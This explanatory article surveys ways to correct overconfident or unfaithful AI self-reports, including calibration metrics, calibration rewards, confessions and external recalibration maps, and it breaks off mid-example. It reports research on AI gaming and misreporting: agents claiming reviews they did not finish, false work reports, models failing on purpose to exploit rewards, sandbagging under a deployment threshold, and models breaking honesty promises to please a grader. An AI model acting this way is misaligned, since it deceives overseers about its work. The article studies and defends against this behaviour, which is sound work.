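# Correcting biased AI reports: by the model itself or by an external recalibrator

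## What a reporting bias is and where it can be corrected

AI systems make statements about themselves as well as about the world. A language model can attach a probability to an answer, judge whether its own code is safe to run, give a reason for a decision, or admit that it left a job unfinished. People rely on these statements to decide what to check, but the statements tend to err in one direction. Developers can change the model until its statements are accurate, or leave the model as it is and correct the statements outside it.

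Suppose a model answers 100 questions, says it is "90% sure" of each answer, and gets 70 right. A user who takes the 90% at face value expects 10 wrong answers and gets 30. The 90% is a *report*, which is anything a model states about itself or its work. The 20-point gap is a *reporting bias*, a systematic difference between what the model reports and what is true. If the model had only random error, its reports would be too high on some answers and too low on others, and the errors would cancel over many answers. Someone who knows the direction of a bias can correct for it, whereas reducing random error requires better information about each case.

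### Four kinds of report

Confidence reports are the easiest to score because each stated number can be compared with whether the answer was right. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. They also offered the models a bet on the same questions, which added one point for a right answer, deducted two for a wrong one and gave nothing for a pass. A model that is more than two-thirds sure of its answer should take that bet. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more, so the stated number is a poor guide even to the models' own choices.

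A model can also judge its own work, for example by saying whether a code patch is correct or an action is risky. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) found that models rate the same action more favorably when it appears in their own part of a conversation than when a user presents it. Stated reasons are a model's account of why it answered as it did. Researchers test them by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes models that acknowledge the hint in the reasoning text they write before answering but omit it from the answer the user sees.

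The last kind is admitting a failure or leaving it out. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review. The models worked as agents, acting through tools over many steps, and the tool logs showed which files each one had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those runs, the final message claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. Counting these cases doesn't require guessing at intent, but it catches errors in only one direction, because the researchers did not look for agents that had read everything and reported otherwise.

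*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 final reports by coding agents with the record of what each agent had done. The record contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial work or failure. If the nine contradictions had been spread at random across the 61 reports, the chance of all nine falling among the completion claims would have been less than 2%. The sample is small, but errors this one-sided are what one would expect from a bias rather than from noise.

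### Measuring the gap

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the reports into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |share right − average confidence|

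All 100 reports in the example fall into one group, so the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. The *Brier score* works answer by answer. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. At 90%, a right answer costs 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81:

Brier = (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25

Restating every 90% as 70% lowers the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.21. The reports are then perfectly calibrated, but they don't help someone with time to check only 30 of the answers choose which ones, because all 100 have the same number.

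The reports lack *discrimination*, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, which is commonly measured by AUROC. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines AUROC as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the reports are identical to one another both before and after the restatement, so every pair ties and the score is 0.5 each time.

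Another model might also get 70 of 100 answers right, but assign 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% to the other 50, of which 25 are right.

| Reports on 100 answers, 70 of them right | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on half, 50% on half | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

A rule whose only input is the number 90 cannot turn the top row into the bottom one. That takes information about individual answers, and much of the debate over the two remedies is about whether that information is available to the model or to the external recalibrator.

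Both improvements lower the Brier score. If the true chance of being right is p and the model's stated confidence is c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is 0.21 + 0.04 in the top row. This is lowest when c equals p, so a reporter does best, on average, by stating the true probability. A score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. ECE lacks the property, because a reporter who states the overall average for every answer gets a perfect score of zero, regardless of each answer's chance of being right.

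Ghosh and colleagues found this problem in practice when they compared stated confidence, after recalibration, with the agreement among ten answers from the model to the same question. On 842 questions, stated confidence had about half the ECE (0.037 against 0.070). But it also had half the *resolution*, the part of the Brier score that measures how well a signal separates easy cases from hard ones, and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). Its ECE was lower because it stayed close to the average.

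Much of the bias toward overconfidence enters in post-training, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by rewarding some answers over others. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces it to human raters' bias against expressions of uncertainty, and *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models, the programs that stand in for those raters, give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence. Rewarding correctness alone does not help, because a confident wrong answer is then penalized no more than a hesitant one. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such training raised the average confidence of the model Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

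### Five places for a correction

There are several points at which someone can correct the 90% to 70%. The easiest is the prompt, where the user asks the model to reconsider its answer or its confidence. Researchers call a model's revision of its own output without outside feedback *intrinsic self-correction*.

Training changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, give a stated confidence p a reward of 2p − p² when the answer is right and −p² when it is wrong. This equals one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.45 on average if it states 90% and 0.49 if it states 70%, so the reward pushes its stated confidence toward its actual accuracy. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to emit a marker of uncertainty partway through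 its reasoning, when a report can still change the answer.

A correction can also leave the weights unchanged and edit the *activations*, the intermediate values that the network computes on the way to each word. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads the model's internal estimate of its own competence and shifts the activations until the stated confidence matches. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, computed the average difference in activations between ambiguous sentences and clear rewrites of them, and added that difference back while the model was answering. This improved calibration only sporadically. They got larger and steadier gains when they used the same directions in activation space to constrain training, which moved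 the correction into the weights.

An *external recalibrator* is a function that converts the finished report, fitted on a *calibration set* of past cases with known outcomes. For the model in the example, it would map 90 to 70. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compares such maps with an activation edit. The two performed similarly for a small Llama model on trivia questions, where the best map reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.568 to 0.008 and the edit reduced it to 0.018. For a small Qwen model on another question set, the best map reached an ECE of 0.016 but the same kind of edit reached only 0.374, so a bias may be correctable in only some places.

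A map can only correct a number or a category, so it can't correct most stated reasons or most accounts of finished work. Those need a *monitor*, a separate process, often another model, that judges the output or the action directly. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 work reports. Its detector checks each claim against the log of what the agent did before reporting. On a score that averages performance over faithful and unfaithful reports, the detector reached 93.06%, about 13 points above a baseline that received the same log and a bare request to find unfaithful claims. The log may therefore contain most of what a monitor needs, but telling the monitor what to look for helps a good deal.

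Prompts, training and activation edits count as correcting the model itself because they change the model's own report. Maps and monitors count as external because they leave the model's report (say, 90%) unchanged and replace or override it downstream.

The line between correction by the model itself and correction by an external recalibrator is not sharp. A prompt or an activation edit works only while somebody keeps applying it, so maintaining one is much like maintaining an external tool. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, reduced overconfidence by presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it and then asking for a confidence. The weights stay the same and the model still produces the report, but the correction consists entirely of someone outside the model rearranging the conversation. An external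 monitor can also be a second copy of the model it checks. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, draw the line differently, between methods that change the model and methods that rescale the score afterwards, and they count extra queries to the same model as rescaling.

### Where the evidence of error comes from

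Where a correction is made doesn't determine where the evidence that a report was wrong comes from. Guo and colleagues put their correction in the model's weights, but the reward depends on whether each answer is right, judged against a reference answer. If a model trained this way states 70% confidence, that doesn't show that it would have noticed its errors unaided. Conversely, a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, sits outside the model but uses information from inside it.

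| Place | Evidence from the model alone | Evidence from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Ask the model to check its answer again | Show the model a failed test, then ask again |
| Training | Reward confidence that matches agreement among the model's own repeated answers | Reward confidence that matches an answer key |
| Activations | Steer the stated number toward the model's internal estimate | Choose the size of the edit on questions with known answers |
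| Fitted map | Fit stated confidence to agreement among repeated answers | Fit stated confidence to past outcomes |
| Monitor | Have the same model rate the work in a fresh conversation | Compare the report with logs of the work |

When training makes a model's reports more accurate, the improvement may come from the answer key rather than from correcting the reports inside the model. Similarly, when prompting a model to reconsider fails, the reason may only be that the model had no new evidence. A third approach therefore treats the source of the evidence separately from where the correction happens. It uses evidence from outside the model to correct the report inside it, as training against an answer key already does.

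The views differ on three points, one of which is whether the model has *privileged access*, meaning information about its own state that it can use and an observer cannot. People who would correct the model itself tend to think it does. If an observer with the question, the answer and a record of past errors can predict the model's next error as well as the model can, there is much less reason to ask the model.

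They also disagree about biases that a model cannot detect. Khullar and colleagues found that models rate output most favorably *on-policy*, meaning when they have just generated it. Whatever causes this leniency might also affect a model's review of its own rating, so it is unclear whether more self-examination can remove the bias or whether the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

The remaining dispute is over how long a correction lasts. Replacing 90 with 70 is right for the 100 questions in the example but may be wrong for harder questions, the next version of the model, or a model with a new incentive to look successful. These are examples of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a method was fitted on and the cases it is later applied to. Both a trained-in correction and a fitted map can become inaccurate under such a shift, and the two camps disagree about which will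 fail first.

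## The case for training the model to correct its own reports

A fitted map or a monitor helps only the people who run it. If a developer instead trains the model to state 70% confidence when it is right 70% of the time, everyone who uses the model benefits, including people who reach it through another company's product and don't know its confidence needed correcting. For model developers, this is probably the biggest attraction of correcting the model itself. Training also requires known answers only once. After release, the model states its confidence on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, and nobody has to keep collecting outcomes to refit a map.

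A trained model can also adjust its report case by case, which a recalibrator that changes every 90 to 70 cannot do. For example, the model can state less confidence in a guess than in a recalled fact, and it could even do so within a single answer. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to attach a confidence to each claim in a math solution, although the only feedback was whether the final answer was right.

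A monitor checks for the problems its designers anticipated, but a model that reports in words could mention a problem nobody had written a check for, such as a test it had just skipped or an instruction it had misread, if its training had encouraged this.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Most training of this kind uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of its uncertainty and ends with a confidence c. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

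R = z − (c − z)²

This is the reward that Guo and colleagues also used, with (c − z)² as the Brier penalty. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

E[R] = p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

As with the Brier score alone, the best report is c = p. At p = 0.7, reporting 0.95 gives an average reward of 0.4275, compared with 0.49 for reporting 0.70. The first term, p², grows with the chance of being right, so a model that reports honestly gets a higher average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove both properties, which together mean the calibration penalty gives the model no incentive to choose a worse answer.

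Wu and colleagues reach the same formula by asking what users need. Suppose a user wants an answer only if its chance of being right is at least t, and otherwise prefers the model to abstain. A suitable score for this user is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, because answering and abstaining then have the same expected score when the chance is exactly t. If the model states confidence c and answers every user whose threshold is no higher than c, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is 2cz − c², which equals R. Training on R therefore serves both cautious and risk-tolerant users, who can each apply their own threshold to the same stated confidence.

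Wu and colleagues first tried stating the user's threshold in the prompt, but the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was. Training it to state a number worked better. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard math problems, being able to abstain raised the log of the ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806 for their small model and 0.207 for the much larger GPT-5.

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They deleted some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model sometimes lacked evidence. Training on correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0% and an ECE of 0.37, while RLCR gave 62.1% and 0.03. On math problems, accuracy was again almost the same (72.9% after training on correctness and 72.7% after RLCR), but the ECE was 0.26 after training on correctness and 0.10 after RLCR.

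Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from the reward. When the researchers asked the model trained on correctness to write the same analysis of its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09, and it used fewer than half as many tokens.

They also compared RLCR with an external classifier, a second 7B model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. On HotpotQA the classifier did nearly as well as RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07 against 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.69. On math it matched RLCR's ECE and separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR did as well as the classifier on math only after a warm-up on 500 examples in which another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written the uncertainty analysis, and the warm-up reduced accuracy on other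 subjects.

On familiar tasks, the trained model roughly matches a good external judge, without the need to run a second large model. On unfamiliar tasks, its ECE was lower than the classifier's, though still 0.21. Damani and colleagues suggest this may be because the model's confidence can draw on the same internal representations that produced the answer. They offer this as one of three possible explanations and did not test it separately.

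### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

The reward needs both the point for correctness and the penalty for inaccurate confidence. Without the point for correctness, the most a model can expect from an honest attempt is −p(1 − p), where p is its chance of being right. That is below zero on any question it is unsure about. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, because the report is perfectly accurate. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards encourage it in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

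Whether the model gains by failing on purpose also depends on the weight k on the Brier penalty. An honest attempt earns p − kp(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 1 − 1/k. This never happens at k = 1, but at k = 2 the model earns more reward by failing on purpose whenever it has less than an even chance of answering correctly.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards on a version of HotpotQA with missing sources. The middle column below gives the expected reward for an honest attempt at a question with a 30% chance of success. Deliberate failure earns zero in every row.

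| Reward | Honest attempt at p = 0.3 | Accuracy on the hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.09 | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.12 | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log penalty | −0.31 | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | −0.21 | 0.0% |

As the formula predicts, the doubled Brier penalty reduced accuracy most on the hardest questions. Compared with training on correctness only, accuracy fell by more than half on those questions and by about a sixth on the easiest. A model trained with rewards like this could end up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

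The log penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. It is a proper scoring rule, but it has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the single point for a right answer. Cutting its weight to about a fifth brought accuracy on the hardest questions back to 20.9%.

Whether a model finds the loophole is hard to predict. The doubled penalty barely changed accuracy on one set of math problems but reduced it to nearly zero on another. Even a safe reward can lower accuracy. A hybrid of the Brier and log penalties, which Tan and colleagues prove to be safe, lowered accuracy on the easier problems in the second set from 53.1% to 33.1%.

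### The cost in accuracy

RLCR's reward is safe in this sense, but it may still slow down learning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that Qwen3-8B solved 40.0% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, after training on correctness alone and 32.8% after RLCR. The paper attributes this to a conflict between correctness and calibration while the model is overconfident. If confidence and correctness tend to rise together, an update that makes right answers more likely also raises confidence, and an update that lowers confidence makes right answers less likely. This is compatible with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which shows where the reward is highest but not how easily training gets there.

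The proposed remedy separates the two. The reasoning and answer tokens are rewarded only for correctness, and the confidence tokens only for being close to a target. The target combines whether this answer was right with how many of the model's eight attempts at the question were right. Across five math benchmarks, this method, DCPO, reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Without the separation, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258.

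One weakness is that DCPO scores the model's stated confidence by its simple distance from the target, which, as Tan and colleagues point out, is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gets a question right on 70% of its attempts and can't tell which ones are right. If the two parts of the blend have equal weight, the target is 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. The model then minimizes its average distance from the target by always stating 0.85, even though its accuracy is 0.70.

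The accuracy cost may also depend on the details of training. When Wang and colleagues trained the same base model with a different algorithm, RLCR averaged 65.3% over eight math benchmarks, compared with 64.7% for DCPO and 64.2% for training on correctness alone. This weakens the original comparison's case for separating the rewards.

### Models that almost never state a low number

The main limit researchers found in 2026 comes from what models report before calibration training starts. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of each model's responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the confidence values clustered at a few high numbers even when the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model based on its own outputs, so a confidence value that the model almost never produces gets almost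 no feedback.

The effect has a simple formula. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model states the value cᵢ, let uᵢ be the expected reward for stating it, and let J be the average reward over all the values the model might state. The network computes a raw score ηᵢ for each value and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient, which determines how far an update moves each score, is

∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

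The push toward cᵢ shrinks in proportion to πᵢ, however much better cᵢ would be. If a single value makes up a share 1 − ε of all reports, the sizes of the pushes on all the values total at most 2ε.

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of getting a question right, but states 95% on 98 attempts out of 100 and 30% on the other two. Here ε is 0.02, so the bound is 0.04, and the actual total is about 0.017. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the total would be about 0.21. The correction would then be about 13 times stronger, although the overconfident report is equally wrong in both cases.

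Results from training largely match this prediction. Wang and colleagues tracked RLCR, DCPO and a third method, CoCA, during training. ECE fell from 0.238–0.258 to 0.078–0.142, but AUROC also fell with all three methods, from 0.708–0.735 to 0.641–0.680. The models had learned to shift their usual confidence reports toward their average accuracy, but not which answers were wrong. A fitted map could have made the same shift.

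The same problem shows up when questions get harder. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. The final test results are better than the training curves: RLCR's average AUROC over eight math benchmarks was 0.82, up from 0.72 for the untrained model. Training seems to teach the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, though less than the reward allows.

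Wang and colleagues propose a repair called CalibSFT, which widens the range of confidence scores the model gives before reinforcement learning begins. It uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate prepared examples. The researchers sample 50 responses to each training question and replace the stated confidence in each one with a target halfway between the question's success rate and that response's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For a question with a 70% success rate, right responses get 0.85 and wrong ones get 0.35. The targets still average 0.70 across all the responses, matching the question's success rate, but they also teach the model to distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

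Because 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, the researchers then kept an equal number of examples for each target value, 34,900 in all. They trained the model to imitate the confidence in every example, but the reasoning only in examples with right answers, so that it wouldn't learn to reproduce mistakes.

Starting RLCR from CalibSFT lowered its average ECE on the math benchmarks from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. Accuracy also rose, from 65.3% to 67.2%. The gains were largest where overconfidence had been worst. On MinervaMath, for example, DCPO's ECE fell from 0.291 to 0.088 and its AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.76. Across five training methods and 16 benchmarks, starting from CalibSFT lowered ECE in 61 of 80 combinations.

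*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling the confidence. Its loss averages the Brier penalty over every confidence from 0 to 100, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each, so each update includes even the values that the model never states. On HotpotQA, this cut the ECE from 0.480 to 0.041 for a Llama model and from 0.677 to 0.103 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for a Qwen model. Averaging removes the randomness of sampling, but the gradient formula still applies, so a value with a tiny probability gets only a tiny update. A model that starts with very concentrated reports may therefore still need something like CalibSFT.

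### Confessions

A confidence score can't tell a user that the model ignored an instruction. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train fuller reports. The model first answers the user as usual. A system message, which comes from the developer and not from the user, then asks for a report on that answer. The report has three parts:

- a list of the instructions and goals, stated or implied, that the answer should have met
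- an analysis of whether the answer met each one
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgment calls

During training, a separate reward model grades this report, or confession, only for honesty, and the grade doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a coding test therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that even when a model can earn the task reward by fooling the grader, honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the separate reward for its confession. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance. The trick has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a false denial might also succeed half the time, but the model can easily write an admission that points to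 the trick, and the grader can easily verify it. Even if the grader is far from perfect, honesty has the higher expected reward as long as the grader accepts the admission more than half the time.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and did not confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this figure as a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher.

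Another experiment used a deliberately weak grader for both the answer and the confession. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, such as "(12)", whether or not the sentence had that many words. The grader's accuracy on the answers declined as this trick spread, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. This is good evidence for Barak and colleagues' argument, although the violation in this task is easy to point out once someone looks for it.

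Almost all of the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the model was seldom trying to mislead anyone. But a reward for honesty can only get the model to report mistakes it has detected, so the people who most need a warning about a subtle error may not get one.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but it made the model more likely to list bad behavior as a failure. Before the training, the model had often said it was unsure. Confessions got worse on one test, which measured deliberate underperformance. In that test, the model read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted to submitting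 wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit, which is arguably the more important part.

The confession format supports part of the claim that a model can disclose things no outsider thought to ask about. The model lists the instructions and judgment calls itself, so it can mention a violation that nobody had a test for. The grader also needs no labels showing whether the answer complied, so developers could add confessions to all their training tasks, not only to special honesty tests. But Barak and colleagues concede that the rigid structure may miss problems that a free-form reasoning text would reveal. When they gave a monitor the confession instead of the reasoning text, the monitor often did worse, although many of those tests concerned the influence of a hint rather than wrongdoing.

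They also think a model confessing to its own actions may have an advantage over any outside observer, because it can draw on the activations from its original answer, including reasoning it never put into words. They don't yet know how much this helps. One test would be to compare a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's.

### Honest reports that nobody rewards

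Confessions get their own reward, but most training for reasoning rewards only the answer. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied what happens to honest reporting under answer-only rewards. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B to admit when it had failed, they ran the same reinforcement learning procedure 20 times, rewarding only solved puzzles. The resulting models solved between 34.0% and 49.0% of the puzzles and disclosed between 25.7% and 90.3% of their failures.

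A developer who looked only at the solve rate could not have told the most candid of these models from the least candid. The differences in candor also came from very small causes. Feng and colleagues saved one run at its halfway point and continued it ten times, changing only the random choices in the model's later outputs. Disclosure across the ten continuations ended anywhere from 0.112 to 0.880. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, and the typical spread was much smaller. Even regrouping the same calculations, which affects only rounding, changed how often the final model admitted failure.

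Admitting failure is not an especially fragile behavior. The researchers also taught the model to open some responses with "Thanks for the question," without a rule for when to do so, and the phrase ended up in anywhere from 0 to 90% of responses, depending on the run. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Training seems to preserve a behavior reliably only if it specifies when the behavior should occur. This supports explicitly rewarding honest reports. It also means that a single successful training run is weak evidence that a method produces honest models.

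Rewarding disclosure directly has the same limit that affects rare confidence values. In coding tasks, Feng and colleagues found that a reward can strengthen reporting as long as the model still does it sometimes, but can't bring it back once it has disappeared from the model's outputs. Their alternative, *reference anchoring*, aims to keep the behavior from disappearing. It penalizes the model for drifting from its starting version, but only on failed answers in a valid format, so that the model stays free to change on the problems it solves.

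In 20 matched pairs of runs, anchoring cut the standard deviation of disclosure from 0.189 to 0.089. Some of that reduction occurred because the anchored models learned more slowly. Unanchored models at the same average solve rate had a standard deviation of 0.139, so about half of the reduction remained after accounting for slower learning. The average disclosure rate stayed roughly the same, so anchoring made the results more predictable without making the typical model more honest.

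A 7B model gave better results. The standard deviation fell from 0.281 to 0.090, and the share of failures that the model falsely reported as successes fell from 27% to 14%. It also solved slightly more puzzles. In the smaller models anchoring reduced accuracy somewhat, and on a second task, finding the shortest path through a network, the solve rate fell by about 0.08. These losses may be hard to avoid, because anchoring the failed reasoning before the report cut the variation roughly in half, but the model has to change that same reasoning to improve. Anchoring only the part of the response where the report begins had no detectable effect.

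It is unclear how common the problem is. Small experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same large spread. Feng and colleagues studied puzzles whose answers a program can check, not deployed systems.

### Pleasing the grader

A model rewarded for honest reports may learn to say what its grader likes to hear. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that training can push models in this direction. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

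A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if they had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's honesty had come to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded, and by late in training it depended on this heavily. A calibration reward or a confession grader could also produce a model that reports accurately only while it believes that accuracy is rewarded.

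The work on confessions answers part of this. An admission can't lower the reward for the answer, so the model has no incentive to hide a violation to protect its score. The weak-grader experiment also shows that a model can become more honest under a grader it knows how to fool. In a sense, confessions use the tendency that Højmark and colleagues measured. If a model does what it thinks the grader rewards, a grader that visibly rewards honesty should get honest reports, as it did in the 9% condition.

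But that protection lasts only as long as the model holds that belief. It might come to believe that the people reading its confessions prefer reassurance, or that nobody grades its confessions after release, and OpenAI's experiments were not designed to test either case. A more direct test would apply the method of Højmark and colleagues to a model trained to confess. Researchers would give two copies of the model opposite beliefs about what the confession grader rewards, then compare what the copies admit.

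## The case for an external recalibrator

An external correction does not depend on what the model believes about its grader. Anyone with a record of the model's past answers can measure how far its confidence exceeds its accuracy and subtract the difference from the next report. This works without the model noticing the bias, understanding its source or helping to remove it, as long as the bias is stable enough that the past gap is a good guide to the next one.

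*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found them overconfident across families, sizes and ways of prompting. It argues for recalibration because confidence scores that are too high can still rank answers usefully, with higher scores for answers that are more often right. When they do, someone can adjust the scores afterwards without changing the model or the prompt.

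An external recalibrator is most useful to people who can't retrain the model. Many companies sell access to a model through a text interface and keep its weights private. *Pinocchio* (2026), a study of uncertainty estimates for such models, fits two standard recalibration maps that need only the stated confidence and a record of which answers were right. Two customers of the same company can also fit different maps to their own cases, whereas retraining would give both the same reports.

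Outsiders can inspect a fitted map, too, because it may consist of only two numbers. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, describes a system that gives the model's answer if the corrected confidence is at least 0.702 and otherwise passes the question to a person. On a legal question about domestic violence, the model gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.90. The map lowered this to 0.696, so the system passed the question on. A reviewer can see the raw number, the corrected number, the cutoff and the decision, whereas nobody can read a correction off the weights of a retrained model in this way.

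The British government already corrects human reports by the same method. Officials who plan public projects tend to underestimate costs. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the official guidance on appraising spending proposals, they must add an explicit adjustment at the outset, based on the average gap between past forecasts and actual results. A department without such a record can use the generic percentages in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, which start at 24% extra capital cost for a standard building and 66% for an unusual civil engineering project. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) raises the estimate for a £100 million project of the second kind to £166 million. Planners can reduce the adjustment by preventing specific risks, but under the guidance, someone independent should verify the evidence first. The percentages come from a 2002 study of past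 projects, so using them in 2026 makes sense only if planners' optimism has changed little. Every external recalibrator relies on a similar assumption.

### Three ways to fit a map

The common maps work with *log-odds*, which stretch the scale of probabilities near 0 and 1. The log-odds of a confidence c are

logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c))

A confidence of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.80 has 1.39 and 0.95 has 2.94. The function σ converts log-odds back into a probability.

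*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a single number T:

corrected confidence = σ(logit(c) / T)

The person fitting the map tries different values of T on the calibration set and keeps the one with the lowest error. A T above 1 pulls every report toward 0.5. At T = 2, for example, 0.95 becomes 0.81.

A report above 0.5 stays above 0.5 however large T is, because dividing its positive log-odds by T leaves them positive. If a model always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time, no temperature can calibrate it, and Shen proves that the remaining ECE must exceed 0.5 minus the model's accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Its ECE therefore had to stay above 0.276, and the best temperature left it at 0.283. This limit applied to eight of Shen's 22 combinations of model and task.

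*Platt scaling* adds a second number, which can move a report across the 0.5 line:

corrected confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

Suppose that a model's reports of 0.95 are right 60% of the time and its reports of 0.80 are right 45% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Its log-odds | Share right | Log-odds of the share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.944 | 0.60 | 0.405 |
| 0.80 | 1.386 | 0.45 | −0.201 |

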